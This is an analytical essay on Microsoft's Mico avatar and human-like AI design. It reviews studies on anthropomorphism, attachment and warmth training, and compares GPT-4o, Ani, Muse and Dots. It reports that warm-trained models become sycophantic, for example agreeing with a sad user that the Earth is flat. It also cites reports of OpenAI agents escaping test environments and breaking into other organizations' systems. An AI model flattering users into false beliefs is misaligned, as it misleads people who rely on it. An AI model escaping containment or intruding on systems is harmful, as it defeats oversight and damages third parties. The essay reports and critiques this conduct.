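Suleyman's rules mostly concern what an AI claims about itself, and a face can suggest a feeling without claiming one. Copilot would have broken his rule against claiming emotions if it had said "I feel sad for you", but Mico could look sad for the user without saying anything. Suleyman could reply that nobody thinks a cartoon is conscious just because it frowns. That is probably true of television cartoons, but they don't respond to the viewer as Mico did.

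People also attribute consciousness to chatbots that have no face. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted by text with GPT-4o for about four minutes. The researchers told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious.

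That figure needs some caution, since many people may have agreed that the chatbot was conscious only because a questionnaire raised the idea. When the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People talked instead about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it responded (23%). Still, some people will evidently say an AI is conscious even when it is honest about being an AI.

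### The worry about attachment

Critics worried more about lonely people and children than about AI rights. The Associated Press article on Mico's launch, published in The Star, also mentioned lawsuits from the families of teenage boys who had died by suicide after long chatbot conversations, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that children use as companions. The inquiry did not cover Microsoft, but the company's audience includes children because it sells software to schools.

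Microsoft replied that it was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". Andreou told the AP that he didn't want a companion that would "monopolise and deepen the session". The AP gave Microsoft's business model as a reason to believe this. The company sells productivity tools and depends much less on advertising than its big competitors, so it earns less from keeping people talking.

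That argument works well for long sessions but less well for attachment. Microsoft was far behind ChatGPT and wanted people to come back. A user who is fond of Mico might open Copilot for only five minutes a day and still be reluctant to switch to a better assistant. So attachment could be worth money to a company that sells subscriptions, even if screen time isn't.

The reply also concerns Microsoft's intentions, while the critics worried about possible effects on users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes several ways companions could reduce people's autonomy, damage their relationships with other people or deceive them. It traces these harms partly to companies that optimize for the wrong objective and partly to the companions' digital nature. A promise not to chase engagement addresses only the first cause. But the paper offers these links as hypotheses to test, and it also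 discusses benefits.

### Whether people want a more human-like assistant

Microsoft's second and third claims have some support. In the ten-country study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just talked to.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of a text chatbot. Some versions had a human name, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times, while others had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Each version was also either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

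People who got both human-like treatments rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than people who got neither. They also wrote more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot wrote more too, which may have encouraged them to write more.

The warm design increased engagement, which is a benefit for a company that wants people to use its assistant. It's awkward for Microsoft, though, because Microsoft said it wasn't trying to increase engagement. A company can prolong conversations without meaning to by making them more pleasant.

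Making the AI more human-like did not make participants trust it more. In a game with real stakes, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, and they gave the most and least human-like versions almost exactly the same amount. The researchers could rule out an average difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also didn't find the human-like version more competent or intelligent. These results are reassuring for anyone who fears that a friendly manner makes people believe whatever an assistant tells them, but less encouraging for a company that hopes friendliness will make up for a poor reputation.

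*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) is less reassuring. It found that participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot than before, and attributed part of the increase to the chatbot's human-like qualities. But people may also come to trust a chatbot because it works, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations. The six-country experiment is better evidence because it used random assignment.

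The results also varied by country. Brazilian participants were more inclined to use the human-like chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth made participants less inclined to do either. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences are tentative. Microsoft launched Mico only in the United States, where the most human-like version seemed more human to participants. It couldn't safely have assumed that users elsewhere would react the same way.

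None of this shows that people choose an assistant for its warmth. The participants had one short chat about everyday topics such as food, and they couldn't switch to a competing assistant. Someone who enjoys a friendly conversation about cooking may still choose the assistant that is best at spreadsheets.

### What warm training does to accuracy

Microsoft's fourth claim, that warmth needn't bring flattery, has had the most direct test. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations with people in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's open model Llama to GPT-4o itself.

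The researchers gave the original and warm models the same factual questions, which covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
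| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

Warm training added about seven wrong answers per 100 questions on average. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so this was a large increase for the more accurate ones. The paper's summary reports an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes the worse cases, since the averages for plain questions are lower.

The warm models did even worse when users expressed sadness or a false belief, which is when they most needed a reliable answer. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a question came with a remark about feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that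 the Earth is flat.

That fits Andreou's description of sycophancy because it pleases the user now but leaves them worse off. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives a more dangerous example. Most models identify the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model might treat it as an interesting idea.

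Retraining can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy often still fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

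The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and math, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. A company that checked a friendlier model only on such tests could easily miss the problem.

This experiment is fairly similar to Copilot's case, because Microsoft had fine-tuned OpenAI models for Copilot Voice and said one of them was a version of GPT-4o. But Copilot's models have changed since, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training methods than theirs. They also acknowledge that users may seldom combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question in one message.

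The study shows that warmth can make a model less accurate when developers add it without protecting accuracy, not that it must. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses to a client. Microsoft was aiming at something similar when it said Copilot would push back respectfully.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer some evidence that better examples help. They studied a different drawback of warmth, that warm models are easier to trick into producing harmful material. They rewrote the training conversations so that the user is disagreeable while the assistant stays warm and calms things down. This gives the model examples of warmth that isn't just going along with a pleasant person. They report that this made all four models they tested safer.

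The two teams differ on whether warm training weakens a model's safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang found weaker safeguards in warm models, possibly because of the attacks or training data they used.

Microsoft's fourth claim could therefore be true, but it is far from guaranteed. Microsoft said that Copilot was not sycophantic and that the company was "pioneering ways to measure AI's social intelligence", but it gave no results in the launch post. A useful test would be to ask Copilot the same factual questions with and without a sad remark or a false belief attached. Ibrahim and colleagues first published their findings as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* in July 2025, three months before Mico's launch.

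### Loneliness, dependence and mood

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on whether a more expressive assistant makes people dependent, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

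Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of the four measures. If the three modes had equal numbers, each had about 327 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of just over 0.2 standard deviations. The engaging voice therefore probably didn't have a large average effect over a month, but the study could have missed a smaller effect, or a large one in a few vulnerable people.

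People who used the chatbot more did worse, as Fang and colleagues also found. The researchers didn't assign people to use it more or less, so heavy use may not have caused the harm. People who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more often.

The engaging and neutral voices differed in their instructions as well as their sound. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), prints those instructions, which told the engaging version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral version to be formal and efficient whatever the user felt. Because the experiment changed tone of voice and wording together, nobody could have told which was responsible if it had found an effect.

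A month-long experiment found a small benefit from a warmer manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its replies in a chosen direction, to make the AI more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version put people in a better mood than the relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 percentage points.

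The good mood wore off as people kept using it. Their ratings fell by about 0.12 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding version showed no significant fall. After a month, the two versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and any effect on emotional health was unlikely to exceed 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. But people stayed attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less, which is more worrying for a company like Microsoft, which said it wanted to get people "back to your life".

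A chatbot's warmth also seems to do little to relieve loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which first-year university students texted another student, talked to a chatbot that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, or kept a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. Microsoft's promise that AI would deepen human connection looks more plausible for Group Chat, which the company has retired, than for Mico.

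The evidence of long-term harm comes from a different kind of product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people helped account for this. But the users weren't assigned to have a companion, and people with few friends may seek one out and also be unhappy for other reasons. Almost two-thirds also didn't answer the second survey, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The study is a reason to be careful with companion apps, but it is only weak evidence about the effects of asking a general assistant with a cheerful character like Mico about the weather.

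### Why a warm face is different

Most of these studies changed what the assistant said, and two used pictures or an animated person. The table shows what each one varied.

| Experiment | Wording or manner | Voice | Picture or face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| The steering experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Yes | No | Only an emoji |
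| A 2026 experiment on decision support | Yes | No | A still photo |
| A 2025 study of peer support | Yes | No | A virtual human |

The decision-support experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), compared eight designs that combined a human or machine photo, a human or machine name, and human-like or machine-like wording. Wording mattered most. An assistant with a human photo and name but machine-like wording seemed no more human than one that was machine-like throughout. Going by this result, Mico's face would have done little to make Copilot seem human if its wording had been machine-like. But a still photo can't react to what someone says, so an animated character may have a stronger effect.

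*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice-only system with the same kind of system presented as a virtual human. On a ten-point scale, people on average rated the voice alone slightly higher for trust (7.5 versus 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 versus 7.2). The paper reports no test of whether these differences could be due to chance. A realistic virtual human may also put people off in ways that a blob like Mico doesn't.

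Earlier research generally favored a visible character. *Wait for It* (2026) cites a 2003 experiment by Nowak and Biocca in which people had a stronger sense of being with someone when they saw a picture than when they didn't. It adds that a more human-like agent doesn't automatically improve the interaction. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews past work and concludes that the experience is usually worse without a visual form, but that a voice alone can be better for tasks such as driving. People often talk to an assistant because their eyes are busy, and Mico couldn't have helped someone who wasn't looking at the screen.

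The accuracy results don't apply directly to Mico because they come from training models to be warmer, and an animation that only accompanies a model's words doesn't change the model.

A face could still affect the answers indirectly, by changing what people say. People may confide more when they see a sympathetic expression, and warm models make more mistakes when users mention that they are sad. This effect is probably small. Suppose Mico led people to mention sadness in 10 of every 100 factual questions instead of 5. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warm training lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points more on such questions than on plain ones. With five more such questions, warm training would therefore cause about 0.2 more wrong answers per 100 questions, on top of the seven it causes anyway.

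The experiment by Fang and colleagues doesn't apply directly to Mico either, because people may bond less strongly with an engaging voice alone than with one that has a face.

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that adds an animated character to an ordinary commercial voice assistant. Deskmate uses only the assistant's audio to animate the character's mouth and expression. Researchers could isolate the effect of the face by randomly giving people no character, a still one or a moving one, while keeping the voice and the underlying model the same.

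Such an experiment would measure the total effect of the face, including any change in what people say and how the assistant replies. To isolate the effect of seeing the face alone, researchers would have to play everyone the same recorded conversation. Hamada and Gu have built the tool but have not yet tested whether the character makes any difference.

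## Three comparisons: GPT-4o, xAI's Ani and the personal agents of 2026

Microsoft removed Mico, an animated character, from Copilot Voice but said that voice conversations would continue. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which had no such character, and users lost a conversational manner that some of them loved. Those users protested so loudly that OpenAI reversed the decision within a day.

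### GPT-4o: attachment without a face

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. People typed to it or talked with it aloud, but ChatGPT showed no character on the screen. OpenAI withdrew it twice:

- On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5.
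- On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for subscribers to the Plus plan.
- On August 12, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for everyone who paid. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.
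- On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and on February 13 it did. This time it did not back down.

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to some paying users who had said they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 added preset tones such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky", and OpenAI later offered separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth had been a quality of one model, but as a setting it could outlast any particular model, including GPT-5.1, which was available only until March 2026.

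OpenAI also justified the final withdrawal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, and even they had to pick it over a newer model. It can also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000.

### What users said they had lost

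Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Most of the rest fitted none of the study's categories.

Some users had given GPT-4o a name and felt that the character belonged to that model, not to ChatGPT. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. OpenAI had not supplied the name or a face.

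Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 30.6% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and only 11.4% mentioned personalized help or a shared history of working together. A post could count toward two categories.

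Both studies describe people who cared enough to protest, so neither shows how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted almost ten times each on average. People also write for an audience on X, and some may have exaggerated their grief.

Some of the anger evidently came from people who had no special fondness for GPT-4o but objected to OpenAI choosing for them. Lai found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice weren't significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and grief.

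GPT-5 also made a poor first impression. In an August 8 post that Willison reproduced, Altman admitted that the system for choosing between models had broken the day before, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The fault may have added to the first protests, but it can't explain why posting peaked around the final retirement six months later.

### Does attachment follow the face or the manner?

People became attached to GPT-4o even though it had no face, so a company that wants to limit attachment can't rely on removing an animated character.

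Nobody compared GPT-4o with and without a face, so the case doesn't show that a face adds nothing. It also doesn't show which part of GPT-4o's manner people missed. After users called later models "cold" and "soulless", *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether those models had lost GPT-4o's empathy and concluded that they had not. If that is right, people may have missed familiar phrasing or a readiness to agree. OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, so some of the warmth that users defended may have been sycophancy.

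Lai cites a case that comes closer to separating the effect of a character's appearance from that of its behavior. In 2023 the companion app Replika, whose characters have animated bodies, removed erotic role-play. The characters looked the same but behaved differently, and users described the change as the death of their companion. Unlike most people who open Copilot, those users had sought out a companion, but the case suggests that keeping a character's appearance doesn't help much if its behavior changes.

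Mico's removal is a weak contrast to GPT-4o's. The press recorded no protest, but far fewer people could have protested. If ChatGPT had 700 million users when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, Wu's 6,270 accounts would be about 9 for every million users. If 3.85 million people had used Copilot with Mico on screen, a tenth of the consumer app's estimated audience, the same rate would produce about 35 protesters, and reporters could easily have missed them. Mico's fans could also still find the character in Learn Live, while people who wanted GPT-4o had no other way to reach it in ChatGPT.

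OpenAI's experience therefore supports Microsoft's decision only modestly. It suggests that Mico mattered less than Copilot's manner, and that removing the character was less risky than making Copilot colder would have been, provided that Copilot's manner stayed the same.

### Ani: a character built for affection

Ani is an animated companion that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025. It looks like a young woman from a Japanese cartoon. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reported that xAI offered Ani and Rudy, a rude red panda, to paying subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found both free in Grok's iPhone app.

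Ani has much the same features as Copilot Voice with Mico, but xAI used them for a different purpose. Tom's Guide described Ani as flirting with the user while jazz played in the background, and Engadget warned that Ani was "distinctly not safe for work".

The clearest difference is Ani's "affection level", a score that appears from time to time at the side of the screen, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC. Users raise it by chatting with the character, complimenting her and spending time with her, and Ani's replies become more emotional as the score rises. One user complained about reaching level 4 without unlocking the revealing outfit that others had described.

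A score like this makes attachment the goal of a game. It rewards people for staying longer, which Microsoft said was not its aim. Mico's color changes and other tricks didn't depend on winning the character's affection.

Ani's personality also came at least partly from written instructions. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* found that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several characters, including Ani, "its flagship romantic anime girl". xAI could presumably make Ani less flirtatious by editing her instructions, without redrawing her.

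Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend* called the companions "entirely designed to capture and hold your attention". S&P Global cited Ani's explicit language as a sign that xAI was less strict than its competitors about what its AI says. It is unknown how xAI answered these criticisms, how many people use Ani, or whether it is still available. We therefore can't tell from Ani whether a romantic character is good business.

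Ani is a useful comparison because it is plainly the kind of AI girlfriend from which Andreou distinguished Mico. The two are more alike in technology than in purpose, so a concern about Ani does not automatically apply to Mico. For instance, the survey linking sustained companionship on Character.AI with lower well-being is more relevant to Ani.

### Dots and Muse: cute faces for agents that act

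In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents, which carry out tasks in a user's accounts instead of only answering questions. Both agents have a face, which suggests that the industry did not conclude from Mico that faces don't work.

Meta introduced Muse on September 8, describing it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as a "secure, private personal AI agent" that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. Later that month, Meta gave the agent a mascot called Jolly. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) describes Jolly as fuzzy, with rosy cheeks, and says users can customize the mascot and name the agent. Meta promoted the character heavily. Its chief AI officer posted jokes about Jolly, and The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* reported that some employees' posts were suggestive. In November, Meta added speech to Muse, in a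 voice that the user selects (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta makes Muse agents speak*).

OpenAI announced Dots on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* shows four plush characters and describes "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each user's dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The fuller Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that people can reach a dot by text message or voice call, and that it gradually learns their preferences, way of thinking and the quality of work they expect. One section is headed "Dots are an extension of you", which makes a dot sound more like a deputy than a friend.

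Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design. Asked about Dots, OpenAI said it had wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work, and that its designers had tried abstract shapes and recognizable objects before settling on a set of shapes, colors and accessories. Users don't have to choose a character or a name. OpenAI also uses the faces' different looks to help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and animates the faces to show when an agent is working.

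Those jobs are easier to defend than Mico's in Copilot Voice. Mico's face mostly reflected the mood of a conversation the user was already having. A dot may spend an hour on a task while its owner does something else, so the owner learns something new from a sign that it is busy. A progress bar could also show this, but the owner would find it harder to tell five agents apart.

Commentators mostly suspected another motive. Wright (2026) noted in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* that the cuddly characters followed reports of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environments and breaking into other organizations' systems. Il Post's *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026) observed that the mascots arrived when the companies' reputations were at a low. Ed Zitron, a publicist and critic of the industry, told Sataua, "It's entirely marketing." Sataua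 also reported that the children's advocacy group Fairplay had criticized the mascots in a statement.

Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people may assume a cute agent is safe. That would matter more for Muse than for Mico, because Muse can handle a purchase up to the final approval. There is little evidence that cuteness has this effect. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, making a chatbot more human-like did not increase trust in it, though the chatbot had no animated face and participants did not give it payment details.

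It is also unclear whether the faces attract users. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Muse was available before its mascot, Jolly, so comparing weekly sign-ups before and after Jolly's debut would give at least a rough idea of the mascot's effect. Even then, it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of the advertising around it. Voorhees describes in *OpenAI's Dots* how he named a dot Puck and used it more and more over its first days, but this could equally be because the agent was useful or because it was lovable.

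### Has human-like design moved from appearance to behavior?

Microsoft's products fit the idea that human-like design is moving from appearance to behavior. Within two months of starting to remove Mico's face from voice conversations, the company announced its Autopilot agents, each with its own identity and memory.

Meta and OpenAI don't fit this pattern, because they added faces and human-like behavior together. OpenAI's dots remember, take the initiative and keep working on a goal without supervision. OpenAI now promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask". Dots match the traits listed in Suleyman's essay on seemingly conscious AI, which included a long memory and autonomy, more closely than Mico did. They also bring back the problem of unwanted help that made Clippy unpopular, although users can pause a dot at any time.

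The industry is still making AI products with human-like designs and faces, but the kind of product that gets a face has changed. In 2025 Microsoft gave one to an assistant for open-ended conversation, and in 2026 Meta and OpenAI gave them to agents that do errands and office work. Three companies are too few to call this a settled trend, and the two newer products are only about three months old.

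Dots also weaken the explanation that Microsoft removed Mico because a cartoon looks wrong in an office. In *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, Siegler (2026) likened their faces to Microsoft's "failed" blob and found cute faces an odd choice for serious business. But Dots work in Slack and in Microsoft's own Teams, and according to *Getting started with your dot*, OpenAI made them available to eligible business customers by default from November 18 unless an administrator opted out. Companies may still decide they dislike plush characters, but OpenAI evidently doesn't think a cute face makes a product unsuitable for work.

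The table compares these products with Mico.

| Case | Visible face | Warm manner | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mico in Copilot Voice | Yes, an optional animated blob | Yes, as Microsoft described Copilot | General conversation | Removed from August 2026, kept in Learn Live |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | No | Yes, according to users and OpenAI | General assistant | Removed August 2025, restored within days for paying users, retired February 2026 |
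| Ani in Grok | Yes, an animated woman | Yes, flirtatious | Companionship and romance | Launched July 2025; usage, xAI's response to criticism and present status unknown |
| Dots | Yes, optional plush characters | Unknown | Work and everyday tasks | Launched September 2026, extended to Plus subscribers worldwide in December |
| Muse | Yes, Jolly | Unknown | Shopping and other personal tasks | Launched September 2026, more than 10 million accounts by late October |
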